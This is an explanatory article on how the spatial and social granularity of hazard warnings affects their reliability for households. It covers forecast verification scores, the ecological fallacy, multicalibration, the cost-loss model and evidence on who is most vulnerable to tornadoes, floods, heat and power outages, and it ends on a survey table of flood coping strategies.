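# Regional and household-level hazard warnings: how fineness of detail affects reliability, and how advice to people at risk can be tested

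## What is a hazard warning, and what makes one reliable?

A hazard warning is a message about an approaching physical threat, such as a flood, a storm, a heatwave or strong ground shaking, that reaches people early enough for them to respond. Unlike a forecast, which describes the future state of the atmosphere, a river or the sea for anyone interested, a warning is meant to make people act. National weather services developed around warnings in the late nineteenth century, when the telegraph first let news travel faster than a storm, and the earliest users were mostly sailors. By November 2025, 119 countries had reported having a multi-hazard early warning system, which covers several kinds of threat, according to *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for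 weather, climate and water.

A typical warning goes to everyone in a county, a river basin or a forecast zone. It is harder to tell whether a single household there can rely on it. That depends partly on how many people or organizations pass the warning along.

### From observation to protective action

A flood warning starts with observations from rain gauges, radar, satellites and river gauges. A weather service feeds them into a numerical model, a computer program that solves the physical equations of the atmosphere from the observed conditions, to forecast rain. Hydrologists, sometimes in the same agency and sometimes in a water ministry, use the rain forecast to predict river levels. A forecaster then decides whether to warn, often by checking the forecast against a threshold, such as an amount of rain or a wind speed. Someone writes the message, and television, radio, social media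 and local alert systems carry it. A person at home then either takes protective action, such as moving the car, carrying valuables upstairs or leaving, or does nothing. The time between the warning and the arrival of the hazard is the lead time, and waiting for more certainty before warning shortens it.

Responsibility for hazard warnings varies by country. National agencies such as the US National Weather Service or Australia's Bureau of Meteorology usually issue severe-weather warnings (Hoffmann, Ebert and colleagues, 2023, *Using value chain approaches to evaluate the end-to-end warning chain*). Kenya divides the work more widely: the Meteorological Department forecasts the weather, the water ministry contributes river information, the National Drought Management Authority publishes monthly drought bulletins, and the National Disaster Operations Center shares alerts and guides the emergency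 response (Pfeiffer, Cotti and colleagues, 2026, *Knowing what the weather will do*, a guide for people who build warning systems).

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that if communication fails between any two links in the warning chain, even the best possible hazard forecast is essentially useless. Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines in November 2013, came close to such a failure. The national weather agency issued accurate and timely warnings of wind and heavy rain, and the government sent planes and helicopters to the regions most likely to suffer. More than 6,200 people still died, many of them in the storm surge, the seawater that the wind drove ashore. Fleming, Rogers and colleagues (2015), in *WMO Guidelines on Multi-hazard Impact-based Forecast and Warning Services*, judge that better knowledge of the risks, above all of the surge, would probably have led to larger and earlier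 evacuations. This can't be tested, but it is plausible because the authorities understood the likely effects of the storm much less well than they understood the weather itself.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and impact

Disaster researchers distinguish between hazard, exposure, vulnerability and impact. The hazard is the physical event, such as rain, a flood or shaking ground. Exposure means the people, buildings and services in the area where the hazard strikes. Vulnerability is how badly an exposed person, building or community suffers from a hazard of a given strength. Impact is the harm that results from the other three combined.

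It matters to distinguish hazard, exposure and vulnerability because one can be high while another is low. In an example from Fleming and colleagues, a family on a floodplain with the money to adapt its house is exposed but not especially vulnerable. Nobody is vulnerable to a flood that cannot reach them. Exposure also changes by the hour, since a windstorm in a city's rush hour catches far more people than the same wind over empty countryside at night. The worst harm does not always occur where the hazard is strongest. When the UK Met Office mapped the risk of vehicles overturning in the storm of 28 October 2013, the stretches of road with the highest risk were not those with the highest expected winds.

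*What Is Impact-Based Early Warning and Why Does It Matter?*, a 2026 article by the United Nations University's Institute for Environment and Human Security (UNU-EHS), gives two messages about the same event. The hazard message reads "50 millimetres of rainfall expected". The impact message warns that low-lying neighbourhoods are likely to flood and that roads may become impassable, and advises households in flood-prone areas to prepare to evacuate. To judge the danger from the hazard message alone, a resident would have to know how much rain the local drains can take, and hardly anyone knows that.

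The second message is an impact-based warning, which combines a hazard forecast with knowledge of exposure and vulnerability to state the likely consequences, usually with advice on what to do. Pfeiffer and colleagues use the term in this sense but acknowledge that it has no single definition. For Fleming and colleagues, an "impact-based" warning adds only vulnerability to the hazard, while an "impact warning" also includes exposure, down to the individual, activity or community. They illustrate this with three versions of a heavy rain warning. The fixed-threshold version gives 30 to 40 millimetres between two in the afternoon and midnight. The impact-based version adds possible road closures across the south-east, and the impact warning gives an extra hour's travel time on one named road, the A111. Each successive version leaves the driver less to work out but requires the forecaster to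 know more, including how to translate rainfall into consequences.

Even the better of the two UNU-EHS messages is addressed to "flood-prone areas", so a household has to know whether it is in one.

### Finer places and finer kinds of people

Granularity is how finely a forecast distinguishes places, times and kinds of people. It has two parts: how precisely the forecast specifies where and when, and how precisely it specifies who. A warning system can change either part independently, so a single scale from "regional" to "personal" does not fully describe granularity. *Research gaps and challenges for impact-based forecasts and warnings* (Potter, Kox and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's open questions what "spatial, temporal, and social precision" a warning needs to influence decisions.

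Croatia's heat warnings are more local. Its weather service set separate thresholds for eight towns. A moderate heatwave is marked by a maximum temperature of 32.1°C in Gospić and 35.5°C in Knin. Within Knin, however, the roofer and the retired teacher share one threshold. Thresholds can also vary by time. Fleming and colleagues suggest warning of smaller amounts of rain when it will fall during rush hour.

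Canada's Air Quality Health Index works the other way round. The 2013 forecast page that Fleming and colleagues reproduce gives a single number for the whole of Toronto, but separate advice for the general population and for people at particular risk, chiefly those with heart and lung conditions.

A message can be personal in its wording while the forecast behind it stays regional. Imagine a phone app whose user has entered that she lives on the ground floor, has no car and looks after a father in a wheelchair. When the county issues a flood warning, the app advises her to arrange a lift now and to pack his medicines. This is good advice if the flood comes, but the app hasn't improved the forecast of where the water will go. If the county's forecast gives a 10% chance of flooding, her figure is also 10%, and so is that of a neighbour at the top of the hill who receives quite different instructions.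 Anyone assessing a "household-level" service should therefore check whether the forecast is household-level or only the advice.

### What "reliable" can mean

"Reliability" has two meanings in this field, and the *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a 2024 reference for physical and social scientists, gives both. In the first, a reliable system consistently issues accurate and timely alerts, so that people can depend on it and come to trust it. In the second, reliability is a statistical property of probabilities, meaning that an event should happen on 40% of the occasions when forecasters give it a 40% chance. Calibration is another name for this second property, and a better one, because it leaves "reliability" free to mean what a household wants to know, which is how far it can depend on a warning being right for that household. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be a poor guide to this.

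The simplest way to check a warning system is to count. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), which works under WMO, maintains a guide to checking forecasts against what happened, and JWGFVR's *Forecast verification* includes an invented year of daily rain forecasts. If each forecast of rain counts as a warning, the year looks like this:

| | Event happened | No event | Total |
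|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
| Not warned | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The probability of detection is the share of events that had a warning, here 82 out of 105, or 0.78. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed, here 38 out of 120, or 0.32. The false alarm *rate* is the same 38 warnings divided by the 260 days without an event, or 0.15. Because the rate is about half the ratio, mistaking it for the ratio would make the system look about twice as good. The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* cautions against confusing the two.

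Detection and false alarms need to be considered together. A forecaster who warned every day would detect all 105 events, but with a false alarm ratio of 0.71. One who never warned would raise no false alarms and be right on 71% of days, compared with 83% for the forecaster in the table, but would miss every event. How readily to warn depends on how much harm each kind of error does. JWGFVR accepts that deliberately warning too often can be justified when a miss has very serious consequences.

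The result also depends on what counts as a case. Here the cases are days, but they could be towns or houses. If a town is warned and only one street floods, the warning is a hit for the town but a false alarm for most of its houses. Analysts often pool cases because larger samples give steadier scores, but JWGFVR warns that this can mask differences in performance and bias the result towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. Splitting the cases by place or season reveals these differences, provided that each group still has enough events for a meaningful score.

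Yes-or-no tables also throw away information, because behind most warnings stands a probability. Calibration is one virtue of a set of probabilities. The other is resolution: how well the forecast separates the cases that will be hit from those that will not. (The word has nothing to do here with the spacing of a model's grid.) The usual score for probabilities takes in both. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it while working at the US Weather Bureau, and its modern form for a yes-or-no event is:

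BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given on occasion i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In words: take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2; halving his figures gives the modern ones.)

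His own example shows how calibration and resolution differ. Out of ten forecast occasions, it rained on three. Somebody who had said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, and would have scored 0.21. That person would also have been no help at all in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The real forecaster, who varied the probabilities from one occasion to the next, scored about 0.095. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits exactly into parts:

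Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, so no forecaster can change it. With rain on three occasions in ten, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A constant forecast of 30% has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.21. A constant 20% would add a calibration error of 0.1² = 0.01 and score 0.22. The real forecaster lowered the score to 0.095 through resolution, which means telling wet occasions from dry ones. Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster, but the same arithmetic applies to larger samples.

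The score has another advantage, which mattered most to Brier. Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who hopes to win with nothing but zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 100%, it worsens to 0.30.

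Calibration is easier to fix than poor separation of high-risk houses or days from low-risk ones. If floods follow only half of the forecasts of 80%, users can learn to read 80% as 50%, or the agency can publish 50% instead. Separating houses or days that the forecast has grouped together requires new information.

Brier scores can be misleading for rare events. If a house floods on 1% of the occasions when a forecaster considers it, forecasting "no flood" every time gets a near-perfect Brier score of 0.01, even though the forecast is worthless. Analysts usually compare the score with that of a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the two, so 0 means no improvement on the reference and 1 means a perfect forecast. Brier's forecaster has a skill score of about 0.55 against the constant 30% forecast. Always forecasting "no flood"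 gives a skill score slightly below zero against the long-run frequency of 1%.

No score measures whether the people who receive warnings trust them. A participant in workshops that Potter and colleagues held in 2022 proposed, as a test of success, whether a service can admit to a poor performance and keep its users' trust. A service can also perform well by its own standards and still leave people angry. In October 2013 the remains of Tropical Cyclone Fitow brought Shanghai 156 millimetres of rain in 18 hours. Fleming and colleagues recount that the city's weather service followed its procedures, raised the alert level as the rain crossed each threshold, and reached more than 18 million people. The orange alert went out at 5:36 a.m. and the red one at 7:38 a.m., on the first day of work and school after a national holiday. By then the commute was well under way, and the roads were soon gridlocked.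 People asked why the warnings had come so late, even though the day would count as a hit in a two-by-two table that records only whether each day had a warning and whether it had a hazard.

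## Why does one regional forecast serve individual households badly?

Suppose a storm is approaching a district of 1,000 households. A hundred of them are on low ground beside the river, and each has a 70% chance of flooding. The other 900 are higher up, where only a blocked drain or a burst of runoff could flood them, and each has about a 3.3% chance, or one in thirty. On average, 70 of the low houses and 30 of the high ones will flood, for a total of 100 out of 1,000, so a 10% forecast for the whole district is calibrated.

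The 10% forecast is right for the district as a whole, but no household in it has a 10% chance of flooding. The families by the river face seven times the stated risk, and everyone else faces a third of it.

### What averaging costs

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, measures how much accuracy the single forecast loses. Under the 10% forecast, each of the 100 houses that flood contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and each of the 900 dry ones contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The sum is 90, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.09. If a second forecaster gives 70% for the low ground and 3.3% for the rest, the low houses contribute 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 each on average and the high ones about 0.032 each. The sum falls to 50 and the score to 0.05.

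The gap of 0.04 comes from the law of total variance, which holds for any quantity Y and any division into groups G:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G])

Y is 1 for a house that floods and 0 for one that stays dry. The total variance of Y equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages.

- Total: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Within groups: 0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.032 = 0.05
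- Between groups: 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.033 − 0.1)² = 0.036 + 0.004 = 0.04

The between-group part is the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, computes it simply as the score of a forecast that always states the long-run frequency minus the score of the forecast under test after its calibration errors are removed. In the district that is 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04. The hundred riverside houses account for 0.036 of this improvement, or nine-tenths. For the other 900, hearing 3.3% instead of 10% hardly changes the score.

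In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) rank calibrated forecasters by refinement. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could produce the second's forecasts from the first's without knowing anything more about the weather. The two-group forecast is more refined than the regional one because anyone can average it to get the regional forecast, but reversing the process requires finding out who lives by the river.

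Rounding off probabilities for the public does the same kind of harm as merging places. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe sorted 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal into broad probability bins. With very few bins, the rounded forecasts given to users would have scored up to 25% worse than the forecasters' originals.

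However, the 0.04 can overstate the value of a fine forecast. It measures the gain over knowing only the district average, and people usually know whether they live beside a river. If an old flood map already gives them the same information as the two-group forecast, the new forecast adds nothing. Siegert notes more generally that the long-run average is often too weak a baseline. In a test on forecasts of European summer temperature, resolution fell by nearly half when the baseline was instead a forecast based on the previous summer's temperature.

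### Do coarse forecasts "give high variability"?

A regional forecast serves individual households badly in the sense that it gives the same number to households with very different risks. The single figure of 10% covers some households with a 3.3% chance of flooding and others with a 70% chance. The variance of outcomes across the district is 0.09. Splitting the district into these two groups leaves an average variance of 0.05 within them. Flooding varies as much as before, but the forecast now accounts for some of the variation.

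The phrase is misleading if it describes the forecast or the regional total. A coarse forecast varies less from place to place than a fine one, and the 10% forecast doesn't vary at all. The number of flooded houses in the district may also be much easier to predict than whether any one house will flood. If the houses flooded independently, the total would have a standard deviation of about 7. The forecaster could expect between 86 and 114 flooded houses and be right about 95% of the time, but still couldn't give a riverside family a more certain answer than a 70% chance of flooding. A forecast of the total works well for an official who has to find emergency beds.

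Assuming that houses flood independently makes the total look more predictable than it is, since one river floods many houses at once. At the opposite extreme, the low houses all flood together or not at all, and so do the high ones, but only in storms that also flood the low ground. Each household's chance of flooding is the same as before, but the total number of flooded houses is now 0, 100 or 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 173. Real floods fall somewhere between these extremes, so how predictable the total is depends on how strongly flooding is correlated between neighbouring houses.

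A finer forecast doesn't reduce everyone's uncertainty. A riverside family with a 70% risk is less certain of the outcome (a variance of 0.21) than it seemed to be under the regional forecast of 10% (0.09), which was falsely reassuring. All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the 70% and 3.3% figures accurately. Errors in them would reduce or eliminate the gain from the finer forecast.

### What area figures cannot reveal

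Suppose that after the storm the council publishes two totals: 100 of the 1,000 houses stand on low ground, and 100 of the 1,000 flooded. The full picture is this:

| | Flooded | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ground | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Higher ground | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The published figures are the table's row and column totals, which don't determine the four numbers inside it. These totals would be the same whether all the flooded houses were on low ground or none were.

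In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson warned against using correlations between areas to draw conclusions about individuals. He compared the two kinds of correlation using the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, against 3.1% of those born in the country, so the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was slightly positive, at 0.118. Across the nine divisions into which the census grouped the states, the correlation was −0.619. Divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to live in parts of the country where most people could read. The divisional figures alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that immigrants were less likely than others to be illiterate.

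Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about areas in this way is called the ecological fallacy ("ecological" here means that the data describe groups). Even when the correlation between areas has the right sign, its size can be far off. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 between individuals, 0.773 between states and 0.946 between divisions. Algebraically, the area and individual correlations match only under conditions that real data almost never meet.

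Anyone who studies disasters by county can make the same mistake. If counties with many mobile homes report more storm damage, it doesn't follow that the mobile homes were what was damaged. Those counties may just be windier.

### Where the boundary runs

Making forecast areas smaller does little unless the boundaries separate low-lying houses from higher ones. Suppose the district is divided into ten zones of 100 households. If the boundaries follow the contours of the land, one zone gets a forecast of 70% and nine get 3.3%, and the Brier score is 0.05. If the boundaries run straight up from the river, so that each zone has ten low houses and 90 high ones, every zone gets 10%. The score returns to 0.09, and the ten forecasts are no more informative than one forecast for the whole district. Dividing the district into eastern and western halves, with all the low ground in the east, gives forecasts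 of 16.7% and 3.3% and a score of about 0.086.

Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, credits Gehlke and Biehl with noticing part of it in 1934, and Openshaw and Taylor with naming it in 1979. Results change when an analyst merges small areas into larger ones (the scale effect) or redraws the boundaries but keeps about the same number of areas (the zoning effect). Altaweel, in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem and GIS*, quotes Openshaw's later description of the areas in many geographical studies as "arbitrary, modifiable, and subject to the whims and fancies" of whoever drew them.

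In Washington, D.C., about 69% of residents in the 2000 census were non-white. Wong averaged the share across the city's 188 census tracts and got 72%, but the average across its 27 postal code areas was 56%. These averages count every area equally; weighting by population would have given 69% both times. Larger areas also smooth away differences, though only slightly in this case. The standard deviation of the share was 0.327 across tracts and 0.344 across the smaller block groups inside them.

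According to Wong, no general solution exists, and some geographers deny that there is a problem, arguing that different processes operate at different scales. They have a point about floods, since a river's level depends on its whole basin, while flooding from a blocked drain depends on conditions in one street. Wong suggests repeating an analysis with several sets of boundaries and reporting the range of results. Unlike users of census tables, forecasters can often draw boundaries where the hazard changes. They lose this advantage if they use county boundaries, unless those happen to follow the river bank.

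### Calibration for many groups at once

Height above the river is only one way to divide the district. Basement flats and the houses around one unreliable culvert also form groups that matter, and the groups overlap. Multicalibration requires a forecast to be calibrated for every group on a long list at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* for algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a mortgage. Their objection to ordinary calibration also applies to the 10% forecast. A lender who gives every member of a group the group's average chance of repaying can be perfectly calibrated and still treat the members who are good risks unfairly.

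The definition goes in two steps. Write p*ᵢ for household i's true chance of flooding. Take any group S, and let S_v be the members of S whose forecast is v. The forecast is α-calibrated on S if, for every value v that it uses,

| v − average of p*ᵢ over S_v | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. (The full definition also lets a small fraction of the group escape the test.) The forecast is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every group on the list. If the list contains only the whole district, the 10% forecast passes with no error at all. Add "low ground" and it fails by 0.6. The two-group forecast passes both tests, but it might fail if somebody added basement flats.

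Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly corrects forecasts for the groups where they are off. They prove that it can repair any existing forecast without making it less accurate overall. Fairness to groups therefore doesn't conflict with accuracy here, although it does under some other definitions of fairness.

Households cannot fairly fault a forecast for missing a difference that became apparent only afterwards. In an example from the same paper, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the city's sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than B's, though they were just as sunny. The complaint is unfair because nothing distinguished A's sunny days from its rainy ones beforehand. Similarly, the 30 riverside households that stay dry after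 hearing "70%" can fairly complain only if something knowable in advance, such as a raised floor, set them apart.

Small groups are the other difficulty. To be right about every possible group, a forecaster would need perfect predictions, so the guarantee covers only groups above some minimum share of the population. In the authors' simplest bound, which they later improve, halving that share multiplies the number of past cases required by 64. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that when each group is a single household, only the ideal forecast built on the true probabilities meets the requirement.

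Checks on a forecast can also easily miss errors for small groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that the usual measure multiplies each group's error by the group's size. In the district, the low ground (0.1 × 0.6) and the higher ground (0.9 × 0.067) therefore both score 0.06, as if the forecast were equally wrong for both. Dividing by group size and reporting the worst group restores the difference, 60 percentage points against fewer than 7. Such a check still covers only the groups that somebody thought to list. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) tries to fix this by looking for groups that the forecasting model has learned to distinguish. But calibration cannot protect people in basement flats if nobody has recorded which flats are basements.

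### When acting pays

A better probability helps a household only if it changes what the household does. The standard way to work this out is the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets it out for users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Protective action costs C whether or not a flood comes. If the household does nothing, it has a probability p of losing L to a flood, so its average loss is p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio.

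Suppose that acting costs a household in the invented district 20 and prevents a loss of 100. The cost-loss ratio is 0.2, so a household that believes the regional forecast of 10% will rightly do nothing. If no household acts, 100 floods cost the district 10,000. If all of them act, they spend 20,000. If only the households on low ground act, they spend 2,000 and the 30 floods higher up cost 3,000, for a total of 5,000. With perfect foresight, only the 100 households about to flood would act, and the total would be 2,000. Compared with doing nothing, the two-group forecast therefore saves 5,000 of a possible 8,000, or 62.5%. Richardson calls this share the forecast's value.

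The answer changes with the cost of acting:

| Cost of acting | Nobody acts | Everyone acts | Only low ground acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 11,000 |

If acting costs 2, perhaps for moving the car uphill, everybody should act, and the regional forecast already leads to that advice. Nobody should act at a cost of 80, even by the river. Knowing who lives on low ground saves money only when acting costs between about 3.3 and 70. It saves the most (6,000) at a cost of 10, where the regional forecast leaves people undecided.

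The Brier skill score can also measure savings. If users' cost-loss ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two-group forecast would capture 44% of the savings that a perfect forecast offers, which equals its Brier skill score against the regional forecast (1 − 0.05/0.09). Richardson credits the general result to Murphy in 1966. Real ratios don't seem to be evenly spread, though. The handful that Richardson collected, for raisin drying, orchards, aircraft fuel and winter road gritting, run from 0.01 to 0.125. None of them concerns a household, but if cheap precautions against large losses are typical for households too, a broad warning may often be good enough.

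Two households with the same probability can need different advice. Suppose two riverside neighbours both face a probability of 70%. One can spend the night at her sister's at a cost of 20, and should go. The other depends on medical equipment at home, so leaving would cost him 80, and on these figures he should stay unless someone can make the move easier. On higher ground, where the probability is 3.3%, most people can ignore a precaution that costs 20. But someone who sleeps in a basement and stands to lose 1,000 should take it, because its cost is only 2% of the possible loss, which is less than the 3.3% probability.

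Warning services mostly apply one threshold to everybody. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives an example of a typical rule, which is to warn of damaging gusts if the probability of a gust above 90 kilometres an hour is at least 10%. A 10% threshold for floods would put all 1,000 households in the invented district under a warning. If acting cost each household 20 and everyone obeyed, the warning would cost the district twice as much as issuing no warning.

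### What the cost-loss model leaves out

The simple model assumes that action prevents the whole loss, but sandbags may prevent only part of it. Richardson shows that the rule still holds if L is the part of the loss that action can prevent. If sandbags cost 20 and prevent half of the loss of 100, the threshold rises from 20% to 40%. Households on the low ground should still use them, though the district's total is now 8,500 instead of 5,000. If sandbags prevent only a quarter of the loss, the threshold is 80%, so they are not worth buying even for a family with a 70% chance of flooding. Good advice therefore depends on how well the action works in each house as well as on the forecast.

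A second assumption is that households care only about average cost over many storms. A family with no savings or insurance may sensibly pay 20 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100, even though its average loss would be only 10. Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk in this way, so more people would be right to act on the regional forecast than the simple sums suggest. The losses don't have to be in money. A person only needs to be able to say which outcomes are worse, and at what odds they would risk the worst one to avoid a smaller but certain loss.

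Richardson's extension still requires that the consequences stay the same over time, but in a flood they change. Carrying furniture upstairs is easy with six hours to spare and impossible with ten minutes. A household can also wait for the next forecast, an option the model leaves out. The model also treats each household as if it were alone. If all 1,000 leave by the same road, the traffic jam makes leaving harder for the hundred who most need to go.

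Adding up costs also hides who bears them. At a cost of 20, the cheapest plan totals 5,000, and 3,000 of that falls on the 30 households higher up that flood after sound advice to do nothing. A loss of 100 also counts the same in the total whether the owner can replace everything in the house or nothing.

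## Which differences between people and communities change the harm a hazard does?

In the invented district, the households at high risk were those on low ground. In real disasters, the building and the people inside it can matter as much as location, and the characteristics that matter most vary by hazard. For example, a household's biggest risk factor may be living in a mobile home during a tornado or having a broken air conditioner during a heatwave.

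### Mobile homes, floors and vehicles

Mobile homes make up 6% of US housing but account for 54% of the tornado deaths that happen in homes, according to the National Weather Service's *Manufactured/Mobile Home Safety*. Those shares mean about 18 times as many deaths per mobile home as per other home. Earlier research cited in the same leaflet put the difference in risk at 15 to 20 times. Some of the gap could come from location, if mobile homes are more common where tornadoes strike. But construction also matters, since about 45% of the wind load that destroys a permanent house will completely destroy a mobile home. Federal rules that require sturdier construction and anchoring for mobile homes apply only in hurricane zones, which are mostly not where tornadoes hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homes that become deadly tornadoes kill disproportionately more in mobile homes* (2023).

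The share of tornado deaths that occur in mobile homes varies considerably from year to year. The National Weather Service's *2024 Tornado Fatalities* lists 33 of 52 deaths in mobile homes and nine in permanent ones. A preliminary June count from the Storm Prediction Center (2025) lists 25 of 68 in mobile homes and 14 in houses, with 19 still undetermined.

Building type also changes which message a household should act on. A tornado watch means that conditions favour tornadoes over a wide area, while a warning means that one is imminent. A family in a solid house can wait for the warning and then go to the lowest floor. People in mobile homes are at greatest risk, but they have to act on the vaguer forecast. The National Weather Service advises them to leave during the watch, once storms are heading their way, because by the time of the warning it may be too dangerous to travel.

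House type explains much less about deaths in floods. In Kentucky, 13 of the 19 people who died in floods in 2025 were in vehicles and only one was in a permanent home, according to the National Weather Service's *2025 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities*. Even a perfect forecast of which houses would flood might not have warned of the danger to most of those people unless it also covered the roads. Floor height matters more for property damage, because half a metre of water that ruins the ground floor of one house can pass harmlessly under another on stilts.

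### Heat and illness

After New York City's heat waves of 2008–2011, the health department reviewed the records of 48 people who had died of heat. *Heat Illness and Deaths* reports that 41 of them were overcome by heat at home. The records showed whether 26 of the 48 had an air conditioner; 23 had none, and the other three had one that was broken or switched off. By comparison, only 13% of the city's adults lived without air conditioning. The contrast is large, but this information is missing for the other 22 people, and those without air conditioning may also have been poorer or sicker than their neighbours.

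Nursing homes allow a fairer comparison, because their residents are more alike. In *Air Conditioning in Nursing Homes and Mortality During Extreme Heat*, which covers 615 homes from 2010 to 2023, extreme heat raised the odds of death by 11% in homes without air conditioning and by 3% in homes with it, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. (The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. When deaths are rare, a percentage rise in the odds is close to the percentage rise in the risk.) The effect looks much smaller than in New York partly because this study counted deaths from any cause on hot days, most of which would have happened anyway.

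Age is the usual proxy for vulnerability to heat, and older people did die disproportionately in the European heatwave of 2003. Among older people, though, an age difference of a year or two may be of little use in predicting who is at risk. *Possible adaptation measures for climate change in preventing heatstroke among older adults* compared 166 older people in Japan who had suffered heatstroke with 410 who had not. Those with heatstroke were slightly younger on average (84 against 87). The odds of heatstroke were 2.5 times as high for people with an existing illness, and 2.1 times as high for people living alone. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between the groups, and a survey can't include people who died of heatstroke. In New York, 18% of people who died from heat had lived alone, only slightly more than the 14% of all adults who lived alone.

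Schizophrenia seems to matter far more than living alone, but few heat warnings mention it. *Responding to the Heat and Planning for the Future* reports that 97 of the 619 people who died in British Columbia's 2021 "heat dome" (16%) had schizophrenia, compared with fewer than 1% of Canadians. If the province resembles the rest of Canada, people with schizophrenia died at more than 18 times the rate of everyone else. In Shanghai, *Temporal variation in the association between heatwave and mortality from mental disorders* found that heatwaves multiplied the odds of death from schizophrenia by 2.23, against 1.59 for all mental disorders. This doesn't contradict the Canadian figure, because it compares hot days with ordinary days rather than people with schizophrenia with everyone else. The Shanghai estimate for schizophrenia is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.17 to 4.25.

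### Electricity and local services

Hurricane Irma barely damaged one nursing home near Miami in 2017, but it cut the power to the home's air conditioning, and twelve residents died. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) examined 54,095 residents of 591 Florida nursing homes, about half of which had lost power. Residents of the homes that lost power had 25% higher odds of dying over the next seven days and 12% higher odds over 30 days. The researchers didn't know how long most outages had lasted, so the danger of a long one could be greater.

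Evacuating everyone from a nursing home may not be safer than staying. Skarha and colleagues cite research on four earlier hurricanes in which residents who evacuated were more likely to die than those who stayed. Good advice for a nursing home depends on whether it has a generator, and weather forecasts don't include that information.

*Deaths Related to Hurricane Irma* counts 129 deaths in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. Only 11 resulted directly from the storm, from drowning or falling trees. Another 46 people died because an existing illness got worse, including 17 whose deaths were related to heat and three who depended on oxygen. Even a perfect map of wind and water would have identified few of the places where people would die.

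A power outage that people could otherwise survive can become deadly when local services close too. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, people in eight of the ten communities in *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* reported that ventilators or other medical equipment had stopped working. Seven of the ten had no electricity for more than six months. Clinics and pharmacies had also closed because they had no power, so patients whose equipment failed often had nowhere to go.

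The effect of language is harder to isolate. *Social Vulnerability Factors and Reported Post-Disaster Needs* (Crowley, 2020) examined it alongside age and sex in 406 zip codes after Hurricane Florence. But zip codes where many people speak little English also differ in other ways. There is also a risk of the ecological fallacy, because data on whole zip codes can't show whether the people with little English were the ones who needed help, or whether they had understood the warnings.

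### Smaller losses, deeper distress

A household's wealth affects how much a loss harms it, but can also make the loss larger in money terms. Prasad, Verma and Patil (2025), in *Household-level Flood Loss Assessment 2024*, surveyed 2,290 households in seven districts of North Bihar, India, after floods in late September 2024. The median loss was 211,000 rupees. Families in brick or concrete houses lost a median of 820,000 rupees, and those in houses of mud, bamboo or thatch lost about 200,000. The poorer families lost less because they owned less, even though the flood affected 92% of the flimsier houses and 71% of the solid ones.

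The survey also asked how people had coped. India's official categories include Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two historically disadvantaged groups, and a General category, which was the best off in this sample. The percentages answering yes were:

| | General | Scheduled Castes | Scheduled Tribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate less | 98 | 95 | 79 |
| Borrowed food from relatives | 77 | 89 | 90 |
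| Borrowed from moneylenders | 62 | 80 | 76 |
| Mortgaged land | 15 | 14 | 36 |
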